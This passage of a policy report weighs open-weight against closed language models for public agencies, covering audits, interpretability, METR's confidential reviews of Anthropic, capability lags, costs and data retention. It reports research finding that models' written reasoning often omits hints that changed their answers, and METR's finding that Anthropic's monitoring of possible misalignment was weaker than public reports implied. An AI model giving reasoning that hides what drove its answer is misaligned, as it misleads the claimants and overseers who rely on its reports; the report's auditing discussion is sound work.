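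With the weights, she can also examine internal states, the values the model computes between reading the file and producing the label. She might train a small program, called a probe, to detect from those values whether the claimant had used an interpreter. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, she can remove the pattern the probe found and run the claims again. If most of the 60 delayed claims return to the fast track, she has good evidence that the pattern was affecting the labels.

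Finally, she could search the training data for text that associates interpreters with fraud. Only a fully open model allows this, and, as with the bus ministry's rural complaints, finding such text would not prove that it caused the problem. It would be better to start with the office's own material. If the office fine-tuned the model on old decisions, and its officers had been slower to approve claims made through interpreters, the model may have learned the same pattern. The office can check this with any model, as long as it kept the fine-tuning examples.

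| Arrangement | Rerun altered cases | Read token probabilities | Inspect internal states | Search the developer's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the vendor's service | Until the vendor retires the version | Only if the vendor returns them | No | No |
| Closed model in a government cloud | Until the vendor retires the version | Only if the vendor returns them | No | No |
| Closed weights on government hardware | While the licence runs | If the installed software allows it | Only if the contract allows it | Only if the contract allows it |
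| Open weights on a commercial host | Yes, though the host's set-up may change | Where the host offers them, or on a downloaded copy | On a downloaded copy | Only if the model is fully open |
| Open weights on the agency's hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the model is fully open |

The rerun would be enough to confirm the charity's complaint, and every arrangement allows one for a time. An office with a hosted model could therefore do a respectable audit if it started early. Open weights help most when the complaint arrives after a vendor would have withdrawn the model, or when the office wants to know what went wrong inside the model. Even with open weights, the charity's own expert would still need the office's prompt and settings, and a set of files with the personal details removed.

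### Weights are not reasons

A woman who wants to know why her claim went to full review needs a specific reason, such as "your medical evidence stops in March", so that she can send the missing letter or argue that it was never necessary. The auditor's findings would be of little use to her. Giving her the model's 70 billion weights would explain nothing, and the EU court's ruling suggests that it would not satisfy the law either.

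The model can write such a sentence itself, and the consultation tools in section one already attach a reason to each label, but the written reason may not be what produced the label. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old and newer ones may report their reasons more accurately, but an office would have to test that before quoting a model's reasoning to a claimant.

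The office can test individual reasons in the same way. If the stated reason is that the medical evidence stops in March, an officer can add a letter covering the later months and run the claim again. If the label changes to "fast track", the missing evidence made a difference, and the office can tell the claimant so. If the label stays the same, the office should not give that as the reason. This is close to the kind of explanation the EU court thought might be sufficient. The test requires a working copy of the model but no understanding of its weights, so an open-weight model's main advantage here is that it will still be available when the claimant appeals.

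Testing can confirm why a model made a decision, but the reason may still be a bad one. The model might reliably send claims to full review because they are handwritten, and having access to it would not make that lawful. An officer has to decide whether the reason is acceptable under the benefit rules, which supports the institutional view of accountability.

### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its answers. It has had some success, and it is the most promising way to get closer to an explanation when the weights are available.

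In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, and the researchers could show that this explanation was wrong. But their method gave a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, all far shorter than a disability claim. The work also required access to Claude's weights, which the researchers had because they worked at Anthropic.

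A method that looks for one known attribute seems more practical for a public body. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female applicants over otherwise similar candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. In the open-weight models, the researchers found the internal patterns associated with race and gender and neutralised them while the models ran, which cut the difference to below 2.5% in every test.

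This is the strongest technical argument for open weights in auditing, because access to the weights can help to repair a fault as well as diagnose it. Karvonen and Marks found similar bias in closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could only observe it from outside. The technique still depends on someone suspecting the right attribute. An auditor who tested for racial bias would not discover that the benefits model was biased against handwriting. Few benefits offices employ anyone who could do this work.

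### Outside audit under confidentiality

Vendors can also let a trusted outsider examine a closed model in private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this approach. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators extensive access and has them publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's.

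METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part about models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before the wider access began. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

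Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would have formed too favourable an impression and, without METR's review, could not have known this. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

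The next round, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was less reassuring. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

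Here too, the private evidence differed from the public account. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's internal central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

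A confidential audit can therefore correct a vendor's public account, and sometimes the vendor's own documents. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the public version. Open weights would not have produced these findings, because anyone with a copy of Claude could test its behaviour but could not see Anthropic's monitoring failures or its estimates of research speed.

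METR was studying catastrophic risk, and its work would not help the claimant who used an interpreter. A benefits auditor would need to run altered claims through the exact version of the model that the office used, and ideally to have the vendor run experiments on the model's internal states. The auditor should also have the right, which METR secured, to tell the public when the vendor has redacted something and whether the findings depend on it. Even that may not be enough for a tribunal. Judges can sometimes examine secret evidence in private, as the EU court envisaged, but a claimant who loses because of evidence she has never seen has reason to feel much as the Houston teachers did.

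METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. No town could pay for that each time it bought a model, but a national audit office could do it once for a model that hundreds of towns use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and a public auditor should not depend on vendors' money either.

### Secrecy in the contract

Public bodies also withhold information. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments by researchers who include contributors to Apertus and its South-East Asian counterpart SEA-LION, notes that the details of government contracts for language models often remain undisclosed. It mentions a 12-month Australian agreement with OpenAI for the "provision of AI" and assumes that more such deals exist than the public knows about. A claimant who does not know that a model sorted her claim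 will not ask for an explanation of what it did.

Choosing an open-weight model does not solve this. Suppose the benefits office hires a contractor that downloads Qwen, fine-tunes it on past claims and writes a prompt containing the triage rules. The original weights are public, but the contractor may treat the fine-tuned weights and the prompt as trade secrets. An expert who ran the public version of Qwen on the woman's claim could get a different label and would learn little about the one she received. Like the Houston school district, the office would be using a result that it could neither check nor explain.

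The office can prevent this with a contract that requires the contractor to hand over the adapted weights, the prompt, the fine-tuning examples and the test results, and that lets the office show them to an auditor or a court. Canada's directive already requires something similar for proprietary components. The office should also state publicly that it uses the model and describe what the model does, which would take little effort and reveal nothing useful to a competitor.

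## The capability gap and the costs

An agency that wants open weights for auditing also needs to know whether the model will do the job well enough and what it will cost to run. Researchers usually express the performance gap between open and closed models in months, and their estimates for 2026 mostly fall between two and eight. Most of these researchers tested programming, science and hacking. The best evidence for administrative work is a German benchmark, but it covers only old closed models.

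### How to calculate a capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The formula in yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, is

lag = D − T

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent calculation of the lag, using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September, 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

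An agency cannot tell from a lag in days how much better the closed model is. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's open-weight Ergo was another 84 days behind Kimi but only 14 points below it.

A difference in points is not a difference in usefulness either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

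p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) put V4 at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 solves a hard task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If V4 solves an easy task 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.9% of the time, a difference of less than one percentage point.

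The formula also uses one ability score for every kind of work. Apertus would score far below GPT-5.5 on that scale but may still be the better choice for Romansh.

### What the government institutes measured

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with models only two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, using machines it controlled, to rule out a faulty set-up.

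In July CAISI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and places it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The July calculation left out abstract reasoning, where V4 had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%, so the result does not prove that the gap had narrowed from eight months to six.

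The table gives some of CAISI's July scores.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 |
| Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
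| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The open-weight models came within eight points of GPT-5.5 on the last four tests but fell more than 30 points behind on the first two. Both of those tests require a model to work through many steps by itself, which seems to be where open-weight models are weakest. Secrecy cannot fully explain the gap. CAISI keeps the program-rewriting test secret, so developers could not have trained their models on it, but the gap is just as wide on the hacking puzzles, which are public.

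CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safety filters for these capability tests. Customers of the ordinary service use the models with those filters on, so they may encounter refusals that the scores don't reflect.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap only in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months UK AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 matched a model five months older.

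The institute also tested the models on a 32-step route through a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The results also do not show whether a model stalled because it could not perform a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan.

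UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

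Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is uncertain because it rests on this one benchmark.

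Raschka calculates that Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the best closed model at release, but it scored less than half as much on a hard specialised task. An agency that read only the 95-day figure would expect the two models to perform much more similarly than they did on that task.

### The latest estimates

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models were four months behind closed models on average between January and late May, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. Its newer results cover narrower skills. Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October, was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

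The two important releases since September give conflicting evidence on whether the capability gap is narrowing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on a related index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for the lag on the same date was 93 days. Advising a ministry to wait a few months for open models to catch up means relying on a trend of this kind.

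The choice matters more to agencies that will not use Chinese models. In a report of 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Ergo was released eleven days later and is now the leading American open-weight model. An agency that rules out Chinese weights therefore lags by about six months instead of three on Raschka's measure.

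### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 is a good example because several people tested it against closed models soon after its release. Z.ai's own claim, which CAISI quotes, is about coding.

| Who measured it | Kind of work | Closed model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
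| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Much of the variation in estimates of the gap comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance, estimated a lag of eight months.

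Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using a single set for all models is a mistake. The mathematics scores in CAISI's table illustrate the problem with old benchmarks. Once every model scores above 95%, the test can hardly separate them, and an open-weight model will seem to have caught up.

The measured gap also depends on the counting rule. Suppose a closed model appears on 1 January, a better one replaces it on 1 March, and an open-weight model matches the January model on 1 June. Raschka would count five months, from the January model's release. Epoch AI would count three, from 1 March, when a closed model first surpassed the level the open-weight model later reached. Epoch also counts an open-weight model as caught up if it is not significantly worse, which allows for measurement error. When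 Epoch required a strictly higher score, its average gap rose from four months to six.

All these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. Epoch's data includes one example, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind described in May but did not release. Both Epoch and Raschka warn that laboratories may reach a given score privately before the public can see it, so the gap between open-weight models and the best existing models is probably larger than the published lags. This matters to a government preparing for what AI might soon do, but it should not affect an agency's choice of supplier, because the agency cannot buy an unreleased model.

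### Which open-weight models an agency can run

The headline figures describe the largest open-weight models, which few agencies could run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the processors CAISI used for its tests, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need ten H200s, two more than a standard server has.

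Smaller machines run weaker models. In September Mozilla used Artificial Analysis's main index to compare the models that fit on each kind of hardware. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single processor 23 points below. An agency with one server therefore faces a longer lag than that of open-weight models in general, though Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

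But agencies rarely use frontier models either. The UK's Consult tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On Epoch's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, while OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model, released in August 2025, scores 141. The GPT-OSS model's 117 billion weights would fit on one data-centre processor at half a byte each. A lag of six months or even a year is little reason to reject open weights if the alternative is a closed model that is two years old. Agencies that rewrite and retest their prompts for every new closed model can fairly count the full gap against open weights. For other agencies, the relevant comparison is between an open-weight model and the closed model they would actually use.

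### Tests on German administrative work

The most relevant public test is MÖVE, a German benchmark for evaluating models for public administration. Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company, built it because it found that German authorities often chose models based on media coverage or country of origin. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026) compares 39 models on summarising documents, answering questions about a text and extracting its topics. All the prompts were in German, and the documents included EU laws, Swiss court decisions and ministry publications. The models included those in KIPITZ, an application that the government's IT provider runs for the federal administration.

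The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine several measures, such as factual correctness and closeness in meaning to a reference answer, so they are not percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Best open-weight model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | Apertus (70 billion weights, first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Mistral Large 3: 0.780 | 0.763 (7th) | 0.770 (2nd) | 0.755 (10th) |
| Questions | GPT-OSS 120B: 0.703 | 0.692 (6th) | 11th | 0.697 (3rd) |
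| Topics | Gemma 2 9B: 0.671 | 0.641 (3rd) | 0.638 (6th) | Outside the top ten |

In tests by Dalerci and colleagues, an open-weight model came first in summarisation and topic extraction. In question answering, GPT-OSS finished 0.001 behind Mistral Large 2.1, which has a proprietary licence. Differences this small mean little, and in topic extraction there was no statistically significant difference among the top seven models. The results support the claim that good open-weight models match GPT-4o on these tasks.

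The results do not support any claim about current closed models, because the only closed models tested date from 2024. The test may also have been slightly unfair in two ways. GPT-4o Mini judged the factual correctness of the summaries, including its own, and language models sometimes favour their own writing. Most of the open-weight models ran with their weights rounded to four bits, which can lower quality.

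Model size did not predict performance well. Gemma 2 9B, which ranked first on topics, has about 9 billion weights and would run on a good laptop if compressed to four bits per weight. A smaller version with fewer than 3 billion weights came fifth. But other small models did badly. EuroLLM 1.7B, which was built for European languages, wrote fewer than half of its summaries in German.

Rankings also varied by document type. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two sets of summaries and 27th on Swiss court decisions. Qwen3 4B came first on one set of short administrative texts and 20th on long legal ones, where its factual correctness score fell from 0.557 to 0.291. A housing office that chose a model by its overall rank could easily get one that performs poorly on leases.

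Topic extraction is the most similar of the three tasks to the bus ministry's labelling. The results are encouraging for small local models and fit what Hilbig found on simpler classification tasks.

### What two percentage points are worth

Suppose a department has to sort 100,000 documents. In its tests, an open-weight model on the department's own server sorts 94% correctly and a hosted closed model 96%. At those rates, the local model will make 6,000 errors, 2,000 more than the hosted one.

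The department first has to check that the difference is real. With separate samples of 500 documents for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 documents each, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. Testing both models on the same documents usually makes the comparison more precise.

The cost of an error depends on its consequences. If a mislabelled letter goes to the wrong desk and a clerk takes three minutes to forward it, 2,000 errors take 100 hours of staff time, or €4,000 at €40 an hour. If each error delays a benefit and leads to an appeal that costs €200 to handle, the same 2,000 errors cost €400,000, not counting the harm to claimants.

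Human review can reduce the difference in errors. Checking all 100,000 documents at one minute each would take almost 1,700 hours and cost about €67,000. It makes more sense to check only the documents the model is least sure of, which an agency can identify from the label probabilities. Suppose the least certain 15,000 contain three-quarters of the errors. Checking them takes 250 hours, costs €10,000 and leaves the local model with 1,500 errors, fewer than the hosted model makes without review. If the vendor also returns probabilities, the same review leaves the hosted model with 1,000 errors, and its advantage over the local model shrinks from 2,000 errors to 500.

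This works only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. If it confidently mislabels every letter that mentions a wheelchair, the reviewers will not see those letters, and a low average error rate will hide a serious failure. The department should therefore compare the two models on each important group of documents as well as overall.

### Token prices

Vendors charge separately for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price.

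| List price per million tokens, May 2026 | Input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on the task. A labelling task might have nine input tokens for every output token. At full price, a million tokens in that ratio would cost $1.91 with V4 and $1.13 with GPT-5.4 mini. But every request contains the same instruction and list of themes, and vendors charge much less for repeated text. If four-fifths of the input is repeated, the costs are almost equal, at $0.67 with V4 and $0.64 with GPT-5.4 mini.

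Models also use different numbers of tokens to do the same work, so CAISI compared the total cost of tasks that both models solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Open-weight models are much cheaper than the large closed models. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid or estimated $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same comparison, Opus 4.5 came to $12.50 and V4 to $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the V4 figure is now out of date because DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level on 16 August. Mozilla calls this the first rise in an open-weight model's list price.

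These prices are all for hosted access. An agency can get most of the savings from open weights without buying any hardware, so the savings are not a reason to deploy models locally.

### When local machines pay for themselves

Running a model locally replaces a price per token with a large fixed cost and a small running cost. Local deployment becomes cheaper above a certain volume:

break-even volume = yearly fixed cost / (hosted price − local running cost)

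Suppose an agency buys two servers for €300,000 each, so that one can take over if the other fails, and spreads the cost over four years. Each year it pays €150,000 for the servers, €200,000 for staff to run them, and €50,000 for space, networking and support contracts, a fixed cost of €400,000. If hosted access costs €4 per million tokens, and electricity and wear on the agency's own servers cost €0.50 per million, the agency breaks even at 400,000 / (4 − 0.50) million tokens a year, or about 114 billion. These figures are illustrative, but that is a lot of tokens for one agency.

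The bus consultation would use far less. If the software makes five calls of 1,500 tokens each for every one of the 100,000 responses, the job uses 750 million tokens and costs €3,000 on the hosted service. The ministry would have to run about 150 such consultations a year to justify the servers, a quarter of the number the entire UK government runs.

The result depends heavily on the hosted price. If a cheap closed model at €1.10 does the job well enough, the break-even volume rises to 667 billion tokens. If the hosted price falls below €0.50, local machines never pay for themselves. By Mozilla's count, the lowest price for a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving roughly every eight months. An agency that buys servers for four years risks losing money if that trend continues. It can recover some of the loss by installing newer, more efficient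 models on the same servers, and hosted prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did.

The agency also has to check that its servers can handle that volume. 114 billion tokens a year averages about 3,600 tokens a second, or nearly 16,000 if staff use the system only during 2,000 working hours. If the chosen model is too slow, the agency must buy more servers, which raises both the fixed cost and the break-even volume.

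Staff account for half the fixed cost in this example, and they may be harder to find than the money. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers about the difficulties of using open models. The most common answer was the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), while 24% named maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. The survey did not single out public bodies. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate these problems.

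### Idle machines and shared hosting

A server costs nearly the same whether or not anyone uses it. At the break-even volume, the agency in the example pays €4 per million tokens. If it uses a tenth as much, it pays €35.50 per million. If it buys the servers for the bus consultation and runs nothing else that year, it pays about €534 per million.

Renting can avoid some of this. Lu and colleagues describe dedicated instances, in which a vendor reserves a copy of a model for one customer, sometimes inside a government-approved cloud. The customer gets a stable version and a predictable bill. The same formula applies, with the rent as the fixed cost, so a dedicated instance is also cheaper for steady heavy use and more expensive for light use. For a week-long job, an agency could rent a processor for just that week.

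Public bodies can also share machines. Thirty agencies that each use 4 billion tokens a year would together pass the break-even volume, and they would need one technical team instead of thirty. Sharing would also partly even out demand, unless every agency works from nine to five. A shared service could run long jobs, such as processing consultation responses, overnight.

On a shared service, other users' requests can change the answer to an identical prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's fix for this increased processing time by about 60%. If running costs rose in proportion, from €0.50 to about €0.80 per million tokens, the break-even volume would rise only from 114 billion to 125 billion tokens. A shared service with spare capacity could offer this slower mode for decisions that someone may later challenge.

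Some local work needs no server. Gemma 2 9B, the best model on MÖVE's topic extraction, would fit on an ordinary workstation. If the workstation and some staff time cost €5,000 a year, the break-even volume falls to about 1.4 billion tokens, or two large consultations. At 2,000 tokens a second, the workstation would process the bus responses in a little over four days. The ministry would have to check whether the small model labels them accurately enough, since a few hundred extra errors could easily cost more than the €3,000 price of running the whole job on a hosted model.

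## Which arrangement is more secure

An agency comparing the security of closed and open-weight models has to consider whether outsiders could read its data, whether they could turn its own system against it, and whether publishing a model's weights endangers other people. Local deployment protects data best, provided somebody competent runs the server, because it keeps material such as the bus responses inside the ministry. Supporters of local models often treat this as the whole security argument, but the best closed models are harder to manipulate than the open-weight models that researchers have compared them with.

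The danger to other people depends mainly on the developer's decision to publish a model's weights, which nobody can undo, and hardly at all on which model a ministry runs. Attackers do not always have to remove a downloaded model's safeguards before misusing it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop such work either.

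### What leaves the building

A hosted model's servers have to read the full text of every request, including any letter or case file that the agency's software attaches. The table shows where that text goes under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What leaves the building | Who can hold logs | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the vendor's service | Every prompt and answer | The agency and the vendor | Courts and governments with power over either |
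| Closed model in a government cloud | Every prompt and answer, to an account that the agency controls by contract | The agency and, within the contract's limits, the cloud company | Courts and governments with power over either |
| Closed weights on government hardware | Nothing, unless the contract lets the vendor collect usage data | The agency | Courts and authorities in the agency's own country |
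| Open weights on a commercial host | Every prompt and answer | The agency, the host and any routing service | Courts and governments with power over any of them |
| Open weights on the agency's hardware | Nothing, if the agency blocks outside connections | The agency | Courts and authorities in the agency's own country |

A ministry that processes letters with Qwen on an American cloud exposes them to the same company and courts as it would if it used GPT on that cloud.

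How long a vendor keeps the text depends on the product. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists OpenAI's normal rules. OpenAI deletes the inputs and outputs of ordinary API customers from its logs after 30 days. Organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu set their own retention period. OpenAI logs nothing for customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement. The first two rules have an exception for data that the law requires OpenAI to keep, and a court order triggered that exception in 2025.

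### The 2025 order to keep ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training models on their articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explain that the order covered logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete and logs that privacy laws required it to erase.

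The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a Zero Data Retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to store some logs from April to September. The parties agreed to exclude conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

If a clerk in an American city pasted a resident's letter into ChatGPT Plus in June 2025 and deleted the chat that afternoon, OpenAI still had to keep the letter because of a copyright dispute that involved neither the city nor the resident. The same was true if the city had built its own tool on the ordinary API, but not if it had an Enterprise contract. The city's choice of product therefore mattered more here than anything about the model.

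OpenAI said it stored these logs securely, but the same court also ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million older conversations, dated December 2022 to November 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), that sample excluded all business, education and API customers. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards the court relied on: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and limits on how the parties may use the material. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

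Removing identifying details works badly on letters to public bodies. "The 47 is the only way my mother gets to dialysis" contains no name, but in a small town it may be enough to identify the family.

A court can also order a ministry to preserve or produce logs from its own server, but in that case the ministry receives the order itself, knows whose letters are involved and can argue about them.

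### Foreign governments and leaks

A foreign government may be able to demand an institution's data even when it is stored in a domestic data centre. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a suitable warrant or order can require a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt. A European agency that worries about this needs a host outside that jurisdiction or its own machines.

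The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, made a similar but much stronger complaint about DeepSeek's own service. After looking at Chinese law, the Chinese government's influence over companies and past espionage, it concluded that China would very probably use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Czechia warns that DeepSeek can share all user information*.

Carelessness can expose data even when no government is involved. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with chat histories and secret keys in it, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). An agency running DeepSeek's weights on its own server had no data in that database. But it had to protect its own server, and a neglected server in a town hall could easily leak more data than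 Azure would.

The record a ministry keeps to defend its labels adds to this problem because it gathers every letter, prompt and answer in one place. A Zero Data Retention agreement stops the vendor from keeping a second copy, while the ministry can still keep its own.

### How a document can hijack a model

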